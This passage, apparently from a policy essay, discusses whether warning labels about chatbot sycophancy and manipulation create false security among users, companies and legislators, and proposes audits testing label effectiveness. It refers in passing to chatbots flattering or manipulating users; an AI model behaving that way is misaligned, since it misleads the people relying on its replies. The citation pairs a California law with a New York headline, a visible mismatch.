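The main objection to labels is that they create false security. Users may assume that a company that warns them has the problem under control, or that an unflagged reply is sound. Smith and colleagues call one version of this a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts people to manipulation but implies that it's safe to keep talking. So far, the evidence on users suggests the opposite, since both the sycophancy warnings and the manipulation flags lowered trust. But those experiments lasted a single session and didn't measure whether people felt protected.

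False security is probably a greater danger among companies and legislators. A company that has posted a warning can blame users for ignoring it, and has less reason to spend money changing the model. A legislature that has required a banner may consider the matter settled. A mandatory warning about agreement therefore seems worth having only if it doesn't reduce the company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells people.

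Legislators could also require evidence that a label works. California took a step in this direction in September 2026 with a law on risks to children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Developers must assess those risks, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could ask for an experiment that measures users' beliefs with and without the label, which would be more informative than checking that the label is on the screen.
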